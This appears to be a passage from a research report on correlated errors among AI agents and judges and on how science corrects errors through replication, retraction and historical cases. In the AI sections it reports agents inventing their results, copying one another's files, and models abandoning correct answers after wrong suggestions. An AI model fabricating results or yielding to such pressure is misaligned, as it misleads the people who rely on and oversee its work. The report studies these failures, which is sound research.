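Bertran and colleagues used the many-analyst design with AI agents built on four models. In about 5,000 runs, the agents analyzed the football data, data from a trial of AI assistance for programmers, and American election surveys. Agents given the same dataset had to estimate the same quantity but could choose their own methods. An AI auditor rejected a third of the runs, some because the agents had invented their results. The estimates from the remaining runs still varied widely, and on the election data they differed even in the direction of the effect.

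Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 agents running on two Claude models test six hypotheses about ten years of stock market data. They modelled the experiment on an earlier one with 164 human finance teams. The AI version cost $1,558, and the human one took about 27 person-years of work. In trial runs, agents copied from one another's files when they could access them, so Gao and Xiao had to isolate each agent.

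Much of the disagreement among the agents was not error. They found that trading volume rose by 6.1% a year when they measured it in dollars and fell by 4.6% a year when they counted shares. Both results can be right, because the dollar value also depends on the share price. The choice of measure explained 95% of the variation in the volume results, so the agents' disagreement was much easier to trace than the disagreement among Breznau's human teams, though the questions were very different.

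The agents also used a narrower range of methods than people did. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data, and none calculated relative changes, which 58% of the human teams had done. The wording of the agents' instructions may have favoured a trend line. Methods also differed between models. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents on one Claude model used one kind of statistic, and every agent on the other used a different one.

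### How often models are wrong together

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with four options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger set of 349 models and questions with more options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Some agreement above the random rate is to be expected, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would attract people too.

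In the 71-model set, two models of average accuracy chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate, the regression estimate is about 74%. Having the same developer added only two percentage points. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Its measure of similarity corrects for accuracy, since two good models often agree simply because both are right, and accounts for how much probability each model gives to each answer.

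Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges picking the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right about 92% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three count as only 1.4 independent judges. Five smaller models were right only 66% of the time, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20.

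Part of this difference may come from mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that three judges each make independent errors on 5% of questions and that the key is wrong on 3%. The judges then appear to be wrong almost 8% of the time, and their apparent errors have a correlation of about 0.33, although their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues randomly reversed up to 10% of the answers in the key and found that the correlation among ten weaker judges hardly changed. But weak judges make so many errors that a faulty key matters less for them. Shared error therefore probably rises with capability, but less than these figures suggest.

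### Nine judges with about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli counted as right the answer that most of 100 people had chosen. The models' errors correlated at 0.39 on average, so by the usual formula the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 questions, barely more than the best single model (71.8%). When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculated that nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never be unanimously wrong.

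Many of these questions are ambiguous, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that most people did not share. But ambiguity does not explain the whole result, because on the 179 questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still counted as only 2.67 independent judges.

Kohli estimated that ten people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of question. This is the most direct comparison between people and models here, but it favours people for two reasons. Kohli simulated the human panels by drawing answers at random from the pooled responses, which removes any habits that particular people share. The same people's answers also determined what counted as right.

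*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) has a similar weakness in its comparison of forecasters. It reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But even excellent forecasters are wrong together when something surprising happens. How often that happens depends on the questions, so a fair comparison would give people and models the same ones.

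Voting adds little when models share errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%, and at least one model was right on 98.4%.

Nee and colleagues used questions with known answers to estimate how reliable each of their seven models was in each subject, then gave the more reliable ones more weight. This raised accuracy from 88.6% for a simple vote to 96.2%, slightly above the best single model. Kohli also tried weighting judges by their accuracy and gained almost nothing, perhaps because his judges differed much less in ability.

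### When overlap is not error

Kim, Yoon and colleagues compared each criticism from one reviewer with each from the other and counted the pairs that made the same point about the same part of a paper. This gave the overlap rates in the previous section, 21% for two AI reviewers and 3% for two human ones. The rates include agreement about real flaws as well as shared errors. Experts judged between 82% and 86% of each AI reviewer's criticisms to be correct, so most of the AI overlap was probably agreement about real flaws.

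The difference in review length also inflates the gap. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms and averaged 4.2, while human reviewers averaged 8.8. Multiplying these averages by the overlap rates gives about 0.9 matching criticisms in a second AI review for each criticism in the first, compared with about 0.3 for human reviews. By this rough calculation, AI reviewers overlap about three times as much as humans do, rather than seven. A reviewer limited to five criticisms will also tend to pick the most obvious ones, which makes overlap more likely.

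The same study contains better evidence of shared error, which comes from problems that all the AI reviewers missed. On average, a single AI reviewer raised 36% of the human criticisms that experts had rated correct, significant and well supported. If three AI reviewers missed such criticisms independently, together they would raise about 74% of them (1 − 0.64³), but they raised 59%. Some of the shortfall is because some problems are harder for anyone to notice, but a developer that relied on three AI reviewers would still miss those problems.

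Models' research ideas also overlap. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, gave 12 models from four providers 102 papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They represented the meaning of each hypothesis as a vector and measured how similar the vectors were, with 1 meaning that they point in the same direction. In materials science, hypotheses from the same model scored 0.72, compared with 0.64 for hypotheses from different providers' models.

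Bisht and colleagues found that ten hypotheses from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas in materials science and 2.6 in biology. Taking one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these numbers only to 3.6 and 3.1. Similar hypotheses are not necessarily wrong, and the study did not compare the models with human scientists on this task. The result suggests, however, that a developer who asks ten models what to investigate next will get far fewer than ten different answers.

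### Attempts to make models differ

Kohli and Hossain and colleagues tested several ways to make judges' errors more independent:

| Change | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt | 0.39 → 0.39 | 2.18 → 2.17 of 9 | Kohli |
| Reverse the order of the answer labels | 0.39 → 0.40 | 2.18 → 2.15 of 9 | Kohli |
| Add randomness to the answers | 0.39 → 0.39 | 2.18 → 2.17 of 9 | Kohli |
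| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | 0.39 → 0.46 | 2.18 → 1.94 of 9 | Kohli |
| Keep only the best judge from each family | 0.39 → about 0.44 | 2.18 of 9 → 1.93 of 7 | Kohli |
| Fine-tune each model on the judging task | 0.17 → 0.15 | 3.21 → 3.40 of 6 | Hossain and colleagues |
| Add five weaker models to six leading ones | 0.44 → 0.19 | 1.88 of 6 → 3.83 of 11 | Hossain and colleagues |

Changing the wording of the prompt had essentially no effect on how similar the errors were, and step-by-step reasoning made them more similar. Hossain and colleagues also compared two styles of judging prompt and found that judges given the same style shared no more errors than judges given different styles.

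**Personas.** Instructions about an agent's attitude can greatly change its conclusions. Bertran and colleagues told some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and urged others to keep trying analyses until they found support for it. The second group supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often, depending on the data set. The auditor rejected many of these runs, which narrowed the gap but did not close it. Only describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible made a modest difference. Bertran and colleagues did not measure error correlations, and an agent that a developer has pushed towards one conclusion is a poor substitute for an independent one.

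**Model families.** The benefit of mixing model families varies between studies. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt as judges. Their errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. At those rates, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to about 1.9 independent judges if they came from the same family and 2.9 if they came from different families. In Kohli's panel, the correlations within and between families differed by only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. Hossain and colleagues found a clear benefit from mixing families on one data set and none on another.

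Hossain and colleagues trained two copies of a model with different random seeds, and the copies' errors still had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, higher than the average between different models (0.24). Fine-tuning lowered the correlation only slightly. Neither change altered the model's original training data, so these results don't show what would happen if developers trained models on substantially different data.

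**Ability.** Mixing strong and weak models lowered the correlation most, but partly for an arithmetical reason. Two judges with very different error rates cannot have highly correlated errors. With the average accuracies in this test (89% and 66%), the correlation could not exceed about 0.5 even if the weaker judge missed every question that the stronger one missed. Lower correlation also did not always make the verdict more accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On a second set of questions, about the safety of responses, the leading models were hardly more accurate than the others, and the mixed panel did better than the leading models' panel (71.3% compared with 68.0%). Mixing models therefore seems to help most when the added models are nearly as accurate as the leading ones.

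**Discussion and debate.** When Gao and Xiao's agents received written reviews from other AI agents, 42% of them changed how they measured something, but the spread of their results barely changed. Gao and Xiao then showed every agent the five top-rated reports. Among agents that used the same kind of measure, the spread shrank by 80% to 99%, mostly because the agents copied those reports. When measuring trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

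Any exchange of arguments depends on models changing their minds for good reasons, though this was not a formal debate, in which models argue opposite sides before a judge. Nee and colleagues reanalysed the published logs of an earlier test, SycoBench-600, in which the seven models gave an answer and then received a suggested one. After a wrong suggestion, the models abandoned a correct answer between 4% and 62% of the time, depending on the model. After a correct suggestion, they abandoned a wrong answer between 32% and nearly 100% of the time. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted almevery correct suggestion but also 48% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o was best at telling them apart, accepting 80% of the correct suggestions and 8% of the wrong ones.

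## Citation and retraction records: what happens after an error is known

Even after an error is announced, it does harm for as long as researchers rely on it. Most studies of this reliance count citations, assuming that researchers who stop believing a paper will either stop citing it or mention the problem. By that measure, a failed replication reduces the original paper's later citations by between zero and about a seventh. Retraction has reduced later citations by about two thirds in matched comparisons, but it often comes years late, and few researchers who still cite a retracted paper mention the retraction.

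### Citations after a failed replication

The Open Science Collaboration's 2015 project, which repeated about 100 psychology experiments, allows a fairly clean comparison because all the replication results came out together. In *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?* (2022), Paul von Hippel examined the citation histories of 98 of the original papers. Those that failed to replicate lost 5% to 9% of their citations relative to those that replicated, a drop that could have been due to chance. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original paper also cited its replication. In *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns* (2021), Felix Schafmeister analysed 95 of the replications and found little evidence, across several models and comparison groups, that citations had adjusted to the results.

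Papers that fail to replicate may even attract more citations. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) combined 80 papers from the psychology project and two similar ones, on economics and on social science in *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed received about 16 more citations a year than those that replicated, and the gap did not change significantly after the replications appeared. Of the later citations that Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read, only 12% acknowledged the failure. They suspect that reviewers and editors accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting.

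That popularity gap is not universal. It was largest for *Nature* and *Science*. Arslan (2019), in *Revised*, found that replication did not predict citation counts in the psychology project. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* (2023) reports that systems biology papers from 2013 to 2020 with reproducible models received about 30% more citations than the others.

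In *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?*, Coupé and Reed (2022) found no evidence that a negative replication reduced a paper's later citations. They looked at 204 economics papers, 111 of which had a replication that contradicted them. They matched papers with unreplicated ones that had almost the same number of citations in each year before the replication.

The best evidence that citations fall after a failed replication comes from *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023). The researchers collected 228 papers that failed to replicate and compared each paper's citations after the failure with the number predicted from its earlier record and the usual rise and fall of citations with age. The papers averaged about 21 citations a year instead of the predicted 24, a fall of 14%, and the difference grew with time.

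| Study | Papers | Compared with | Effect of a failed replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| von Hippel | 98 in psychology | Papers that replicated | 5–9% fewer citations, not significant |
| Schafmeister | 95 in psychology | Several comparison groups | Little or none |
| Serra-Garcia and Gneezy | 80 in three projects | Papers that replicated | No significant change |
| Coupé and Reed | 204 in economics | Unreplicated papers with similar citation histories | No evidence of a fall |
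| Clark and colleagues | 228 in psychology, all failed | The same papers before the failure | 14% fewer citations |

Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler (2026) are conducting a larger analysis, *Do Replications Influence the Impact of Original Claims?*, which uses a database of more than 1,000 replications to compare papers that failed to replicate with matched controls. They presented preliminary results in May 2026, but the project's website lists only the study plan. FORRT's *Explore replication and reproduction evidence* reports no apparent link in the database between a replication's outcome and later citations. This finding is only descriptive, because citations tend to grow over time anyway and researchers do not choose at random which papers to replicate.

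### Why the estimates differ

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's results are closer to Clark and colleagues' than they look. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that the failed papers lost about 1.2 citations a year relative to the others, with a standard error of 0.94. The true change could plausibly range from a gain of 0.6 to a loss of 3.1, and that loss is close to the 3.3 that Clark and colleagues estimated. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's citation data also ended in 2019, one year after the *Nature* and *Science* replications appeared, so they would largely have missed an effect that builds up slowly. Clark and colleagues calculated that a study like theirs needs about 100 failed papers to have an 80% chance of detecting the immediate drop, and the 2015 psychology project had only about 60.

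Clark and colleagues may also have overestimated the fall. They had no comparison group of papers without a failed replication, and they acknowledge that other criticism of the same findings could have reduced citations. Psychologists were also becoming more suspicious of small studies in general during those years. Replicators may often pick papers at the peak of their fame, when citations would soon decline anyway. Coupé and Reed's matching guards better against these problems, but economists may respond to replications differently from psychologists. Most of the evidence fits a small effect that takes years to appear, at least in psychology.

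The response to a contradicted finding can be weak even when the contradiction is well publicised. In *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021) studied four prominent cases in which many laboratories had jointly contradicted a finding, with samples 23 to 211 times as large as the original ones. They read 604 articles that cited the original papers and judged whether each citation was favourable. For a 1988 study of whether facial expressions affect emotions, the favourable share fell from 88% to 78%, and the share of citing articles that also cited the replication rose from 13% to 41%. For a 1998 study of whether willpower runs out with use, the favourable share barely moved, from 79% to 77%, and only about a fifth of citing articles mentioned the replication. Of the 60 articles that cited both an original study and its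 replication but still favoured the original, about half gave a reason.

Researchers need not abandon a claim after one failed replication. The typical replication from the SCORE project would detect a small but real effect about 65% of the time. If 2.5% of false claims replicate by luck, a failure multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.35/0.975, or 0.36. A reader who was 80% sure beforehand should still be about 59% sure. Some replications are also faulty. *Confounds in “Failed” Replications* (2019) describes several from the 2015 project in which the original authors found problems in the new data, although the project's records continued to list them as failures.

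These excuses are weaker for Hardwicke and colleagues' cases, where the replications had thousands of participants. Defenders of the original findings have criticised those replications too, mostly for differences in method. But an author who finds such a criticism convincing can say so, and readers cannot judge the criticism if the paper does not mention the replication.

Many authors probably never learn that a replication exists. Association for Psychological Science's *A Little Help to “Self-Correction”*, a summary of von Hippel's work, explains that search engines favour papers with many citations, so a famous original appears above the newer study that contradicts it. Von Hippel compares this to the way mapmakers copied, for decades, mountains that early explorers had invented. Weinerova, Wallrich and Röseler point out in *Did you know this study was replicated?* that, until recently,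 a researcher who wanted to know whether anyone had repeated a study might have had to search the supplementary files of more than 20 replication projects. They have helped to build a browser extension and a plug-in for reference managers that show known replications beside each paper. FORRT's *Making Replications Count* lists a randomised trial of notifying preprint authors about replications, which would test whether better information changes what they write.

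### What retraction adds

A retraction carries more weight than a failed replication because the journal withdraws its support for the paper. Retractions are also rare. *Nature* counted a record of more than 10,000 in 2023, most of them from a single publisher, Hindawi, but that was still only about one for every 500 papers published.

*Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) measured the time from publication to retraction for 25,480 research articles. The median was 640 days and the mean 1,045. Journals retracted a quarter of the articles within 285 days, but took more than 1,387 days to retract another quarter and 81 years to retract one. Retractions for serious misconduct, such as fabricated data, took longer than others.

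These figures understate the delay because they leave out papers that journals have yet to retract. The understatement is greater for recent papers because the data end in 2023, so a paper from 2021 could appear only if its journal retracted it within three years. Joëts and Mignon suggest that shorter times for newer papers may reflect better practice, but the cut-off must account for some of the difference.

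A retraction seems to reduce a paper's citations much more than a failed replication does. Coupé and Reed cite two studies of biomedical papers. Jeffrey Furman and colleagues found that retracted papers received 65% fewer citations a year than matched papers, and Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that they received 69% fewer. Azoulay's group also found that citations to other papers on related subjects fell by 5% to 10%, so some readers evidently became wary of the whole line of work.

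Articles that still cite retracted papers rarely mention the retraction. Hsiao and Schneider (2022), in *Continued use of retracted papers*, collected 13,252 passages, mostly single sentences, that cited retracted biomedical papers after the year of retraction. Only 722 (5.4%) acknowledged the retraction. Authors also cited the papers in much the same parts of their articles as they had before the retraction. The count may slightly understate how many authors knew, since an author who mentions the retraction once may not repeat it at every citation.

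Citations of a retracted paper can fall sharply even if few of the remaining citations mention the retraction. Suppose that 100 authors would have cited a paper if the journal had not retracted it. Sixty-five hear of the retraction and leave the paper out, two cite it and mention the retraction, and 33 never hear of the retraction and cite the paper as usual. Citations then fall by 65%, and only 2 of the remaining 35 (6%) acknowledge the retraction, even though two thirds of the authors knew about it. The 5.4% figure covers only people who still cite retracted papers, so it does not show how many have stopped.

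Citing papers acknowledge a retraction much more often when it is notorious. Hsiao and Schneider's review of earlier work includes Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, which *The Lancet* partly retracted in 2004 and fully retracted in 2010. Of the citations to Wakefield's paper, 38% acknowledged a retraction between 2005 and 2010, and 72% did between 2011 and 2018. Few errors attract so much attention, and a little-known paper on AI monitoring that contained an error would probably be treated more like the typical retracted paper than like Wakefield's.

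Retraction may come too late to reduce citations. In 2026 Hugo Studd and colleagues followed 172 clinical trial papers by one nutrition researcher, Zatollah Asemi, whose work they had flagged to journals in 2019. Journals had retracted 23 of the papers and attached some other notice to 79. Retraction Watch's *Black marks on published papers don’t change citation rates, new study finds* reports that neither kind of notice made a meaningful difference to citations. The notices came an average of five years after publication, around when citations to such papers peak and start to fall anyway.

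Jodi Schneider, who co-wrote the earlier study of citation passages, doubted that this result applies more widely. Studd and colleagues replied that the reports had appeared in 65 journals from 25 publishers. But 23 retractions are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The comparison may also mask an effect, because readers who lost confidence in the author could have stopped citing his unflagged papers too.

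Corrections spread even more slowly outside the journals. Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Collaborative Maintenance Falls Short*, traced 1,181 citations of retracted papers on English Wikipedia through the pages' revision histories. They classed 71.6% as problematic, because an editor had added the citation before the retraction, or had added it afterwards without a warning in the text. These citations lasted a median of 3.68 years before someone removed them or added a warning. Editors acted faster when a paper had received a lot of attention on Twitter, and more slowly when other scientists had cited it often.

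### The race between fraud and correction

To keep up, journals have to retract papers faster than false ones appear. Paper mills, businesses that sell mass-produced and often fabricated research papers, make this harder. In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) combined several experts' lists into a collection of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products. They then estimated how quickly the yearly number of these papers was growing, and did the same for retracted papers and papers with comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems.

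| Papers per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 16-fold |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5-fold |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2-fold |
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3-fold |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times. A number that doubles every 1.5 years doubles four times in six years. If there were 1,000 suspected papers and 1,000 retracted papers in one year, six years later there would be 16,000 suspected papers and about 3,500 retracted ones, a 4.5-fold increase in the ratio of suspected to retracted papers. Richardson and colleagues report that suspected papers already outnumber retracted ones, so the real ratio starts above one.

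This growth in suspected papers cannot continue indefinitely, since they would eventually outnumber all papers. Some of it may come from better detection, because experts have been searching harder and mostly in certain fields. Richardson (2025) adds in *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise*, a blog post on the study, that there is still no standard definition of a paper mill. However, most experts believe that the great majority of paper-mill papers remain undetected.

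The retraction rate for suspected papers is less sensitive to these problems. Journals had retracted 28.7% of the suspected papers that Richardson and colleagues could look up, and the researchers expect that only about a quarter of suspected papers will ever be retracted if current trends continue. The rate was not much higher, at 34.1%, for the 2,213 papers they found linked by duplicated images, even though this evidence is stronger because it implies that the studies did not take place as described.

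A few editors can handle a large share of a journal's retracted papers. At *PLOS ONE*, a large journal that names the editor of each paper, Richardson and colleagues identified 45 editors who had accepted papers that were retracted or drew PubPeer comments far more often than chance would explain. They made up 0.25% of the journal's editors and handled 1.3% of its papers, but 30.2% of its retracted ones. By these figures, the journal retracted about 6% of the papers they had accepted, compared with 0.2% for all other editors. More than half of the 45 had also written papers that the journal retracted.

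The contrast partly reflects how the list was made, because a high retraction rate was one of the two criteria for listing an editor. The journal may also have examined these editors' papers more closely once it suspected them. Even so, the pattern suggests that checking editors can be more efficient than checking papers one at a time. Publishers seem to have moved in this direction, since most retractions in 2023 came in batches of more than ten.

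Fraudsters adapt, however. Richardson and colleagues tracked a company that advertises guaranteed publication and lists the journals it can offer. When Scopus, a major index of scientific literature, dropped a group of these journals, the company removed them from its list and added new ones. Scopus and its main competitor each drop about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected paper-mill products.

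An AI developer has no reason to buy fake papers, but the same arithmetic applies to honest errors. If the output of its AI researchers doubles every year while its capacity to check that output doubles every two years, the share it can check halves every two years. Corrections would have to become faster or better targeted to keep the number of uncorrected errors from growing.

### What citations do not measure

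Authors cite papers for many reasons besides believing them. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (2015) argues that they choose sources mainly to persuade readers of the value of their own work. Some cite a paper for its method, to give the history of a topic, or to criticise it. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* (2020) treats citations as a measure of scientific interest, which is probably more accurate than treating them as a sign of belief.

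Citation counts can make correction look weaker than it is. Clark and colleagues cite estimates that between 3% and 12% of citations after a failed replication are critical, so favourable citations must have fallen somewhat more than total citations. Researchers may also change their minds but keep citing the same papers. In a 2021 study by Alex McDiarmid and colleagues, psychologists who saw the results of replications often revised their beliefs, though only modestly. They knew they were being observed, and they may respond differently when their own work is at stake.

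Citation counts can also overstate how much has been corrected. *Psychology, replication & beyond* (2016) argues that psychologists mostly abandon ideas because they lose interest, which lowers citations without correcting anything. A claim can also remain in use after citations to it disappear. One case study that Hsiao and Schneider describe followed a retracted paper through two generations of citations. Of 161 articles in the second generation, 23 relied on information from the retracted paper without citing it.

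Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, offer a more direct test because researchers can recalculate them without the faulty studies. In 2025 Chang Xu and colleagues removed retracted trials from 3,902 meta-analyses that had included them. This reversed the direction of the combined effect in about 8% of cases and changed whether it was statistically significant in 16%. Recalculating shows how much the errors mattered, which citation counts cannot show, but it works only in fields with many comparable studies.

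Textbooks show what a field teaches as settled, and researchers could compare editions to see when a refuted claim disappears. Textbooks may be slow to change, since their conclusions often rest on one influential article. In medicine, prescription records and treatment guidelines show whether a claim still affects patients. But doctors may change a treatment for unrelated reasons, such as price, so the timing needs careful study.

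Developers of AI researchers could measure reliance more directly than these methods allow. If agents logged every earlier result they used, developers could withdraw a false result, rerun the projects that depended on it and count how many conclusions changed. The log would still miss claims that a model learned in training and used without looking them up.

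## Historical cases: fast and slow correction

Chemists dropped one false result within months, while biologists miscounted human chromosomes for more than thirty years. Citation averages do not explain the difference, but case histories can suggest reasons if we ask the same questions of each: how long the error lasted, what resources a decisive test required, who gained from running it, whether there was a rival answer, and what settled the matter. In the cases below, errors disappeared quickly when the test required few resources, somebody badly wanted the answer, and few people had built on the claim.

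### Three quick corrections

The first case began on 12 March 1900, when Wilhelm Ostwald, a founder of physical chemistry, told the German company BASF that he had made ammonia from nitrogen and hydrogen over hot iron wire (Travis 2015, *Nitrogen, Novel High-Pressure Chemistry, and the German War Effort (1900-1918)*). According to von Hippel's *When Does Science Self-Correct?*, ammonia made from air would mean almost unlimited fertiliser and explosives, and Ostwald wanted a million marks for the process. BASF asked Carl Bosch, a chemist who had joined a year earlier, to test it.

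Bosch got only traces of ammonia, and the reaction soon stopped. He suspected that the nitrogen was coming from the iron. To test this, he passed pure hydrogen over one heated iron wire and a mixture of hydrogen and nitrogen over another. The pure hydrogen should have produced no ammonia, but it produced 6.2 milligrams, compared with 3.6 from the mixture. He then ran pure hydrogen through Ostwald's own apparatus for 25 hours and again got ammonia. Ostwald complained that BASF had given the job to a beginner who knew nothing. But a second company, Hoechst, soon reached a similar conclusion, and Ostwald withdrew his patent application. BASF's biography *Carl Bosch (1874–1940)* says the episode earned Bosch a recommendation for greater responsibilities.

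Ostwald's general idea was sound. His patent application called for heat, high pressure, a metal catalyst and recirculated gas, much like the process that Fritz Haber demonstrated in 1909. Chemists abandoned Ostwald's false result within months but took nine years to replace it with a working process. Chemists had made the same mistake throughout the nineteenth century, reporting that they had made ammonia from its elements when the nitrogen really came from impurities or iron, and each refutation had done little to stop the next false report.

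The cold fusion claim took a little longer to correct. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature, in a jar of heavy water with a palladium electrode. Their main evidence was that the jar gave off more heat than the electric current supplied. Fusion on that scale should also have produced enough radiation to kill anyone standing nearby. Laboratories around the world tried the experiment at once, and a few reported success. One of them, at Georgia Tech, withdrew its claim within days because its neutron detector had been reacting to heat. By early May a group at Caltech had reported neither extra heat nor radiation, and in November an advisory panel to the US Department of Energy called the evidence unpersuasive. A small group of believers has continued since.

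The third correction took about four weeks. In July 2023 a South Korean team posted papers claiming that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, conducted electricity without resistance at room temperature and ordinary pressure. The ingredients were common and the recipe took a few days, so dozens of laboratories and some amateurs tried it. The team's strongest evidence was a sharp drop in resistance at about 104 °C. Other researchers pointed out that the recipe also produces copper sulfide, which changes structure at about that temperature and causes a similar drop. A group at a Max Planck institute in Stuttgart then grew pure crystals of LK-99 and found that they were insulators.

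In both the ammonia and LK-99 cases, critics showed how an impurity had produced the result. Showing the cause is much more convincing than a failed replication, which the original researchers can blame on the replicator's lack of skill, as Ostwald did. An automated researcher that cannot reproduce a result should therefore also try to produce it by deliberately introducing a suspected error.

### Forty-eight chromosomes

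In 1923 the American zoologist Theophilus Painter reported that human cells have 48 chromosomes, and textbooks repeated the number until 1956. The correct number is 46. Painter worked with thin slices of tissue in which the chromosomes overlapped, so counting them required judgement. Two years earlier he had written that he could find only 46 in his clearest cells.

The technical obstacle largely disappeared in 1952, when T. C. Hsu discovered by accident that a dilute salt solution makes cells swell and spreads their chromosomes apart. Hsu still reported 48 chromosomes. In Lund, Sweden, Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan used this method on cultured lung cells from embryos, along with a drug that stops cells mid-division, and counted 46 in nearly every cell. They mentioned in their 1956 paper that colleagues had recently put aside a study of human liver cells because they repeatedly counted 46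 chromosomes and could not find all 48.

Poor technique explains most of the delay, but expectation evidently mattered too, since people with adequate slides trusted the textbook over their own counts. The error also did no harm, because no diagnosis depended on the chromosome count until 1959, when Jérôme Lejeune and colleagues reported that people with Down syndrome have an extra chromosome. By then other researchers had confirmed the new count. Biologists corrected the error quickly once the evidence was clear, because they could settle the question with a microscope and had no theory to give up.

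### Continental drift

Alfred Wegener, a German meteorologist, proposed in 1912 that the continents had once formed a single landmass and then moved apart. He pointed to matching coastlines, rocks and fossils on opposite sides of the Atlantic. Most geologists believed the continents had not moved, and many explained the fossils by land bridges that had since sunk. The physicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that the forces Wegener suggested were far too weak to move a continent.

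Wegener proposed the most obvious test of continental drift, which was to measure the movement directly. He cited surveys that seemed to show Greenland drifting west by tens of metres a year. These surveys were wrong, and so gave false support to a theory that was broadly true. The real movement is a few centimetres a year, which no instrument of the time could have detected.

The lack of a mechanism only partly explains why many geologists rejected continental drift. Arthur Holmes, a British geologist, suggested in the late 1920s that slow currents of hot rock beneath the crust could carry the continents, which is close to the modern view. In *The Rejection of Continental Drift* (1999), the historian Naomi Oreskes argues that American geologists resisted mainly because the theory clashed with their ideas of how to do geology. They distrusted people who started from a grand theory and collected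 evidence for it. In South Africa, where the matching rocks were close at hand, Alexander du Toit became one of the theory's strongest supporters.

The decisive evidence for continental drift came from the sea floor. After the Second World War, research ships, many of them paid for by navies, towed magnetometers across the oceans and detected stripes of alternating magnetism. In 1963 Fred Vine and Drummond Matthews proposed that new sea floor forms at mid-ocean ridges, records the direction of the Earth's magnetic field as it cools, and moves outwards on both sides. The field reverses from time to time, so the stripes on either side of a ridge should mirror each other. Lawrence Morley had the same idea independently, but two journals rejected his paper. In 1966 a survey in the South Pacific showed an almost perfectly symmetrical pattern, and most geologists changed their minds within a few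 years.

### Candidate genes for depression

From the 1990s, psychiatric researchers tested whether particular genes made people prone to depression. They chose genes for biological reasons. For example, they studied a gene involved in transporting serotonin because many antidepressants act on the serotonin system. The best-known study, by Avshalom Caspi and colleagues in 2003, followed 847 New Zealanders and reported that stressful events led to depression more often in people with one version of this gene. Researchers went on to publish hundreds more papers on this gene alone.

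In 2011 Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed psychiatric studies of interactions between genes and environment, and found that 96% of first reports were positive but only 27% of replication attempts were. Work on candidate genes continued despite this early warning. In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 most-studied candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people, and found that as a group they were no more closely related to depression than other genes were.

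Individual laboratories could not have settled the question. A common genetic variant that matters for depression typically changes the odds of having it by a few per cent. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% change in the odds at the usual threshold for statistical significance, researchers need roughly 14,000 people with depression and 14,000 without it. Early studies often had a few hundred people in total.

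They also needed a stricter standard. Suppose ten of a million variants matter, and a study is large enough to detect 80% of those ten. At the usual 5% rate of false alarms, it would find eight real variants and about 50,000 false ones. Genome-wide studies, which test variants across all the chromosomes at once, accept only results that chance would produce less than once in 20 million tests. Under that standard, the study would need many more people to keep its 80% detection rate, but it would then find eight real variants and most likely no false ones.

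Pollanen argues that the field could not have reached this point through small improvements, because the new threshold made a positive result about a million times stronger as evidence. Pollanen is right about the statistics, but the argument makes the delay sound more inevitable than it was. Duncan and Keller had made most of the argument eight years before Border's paper, and researchers could have stopped trusting small studies without waiting for large ones.

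### The amyloid account of Alzheimer's disease

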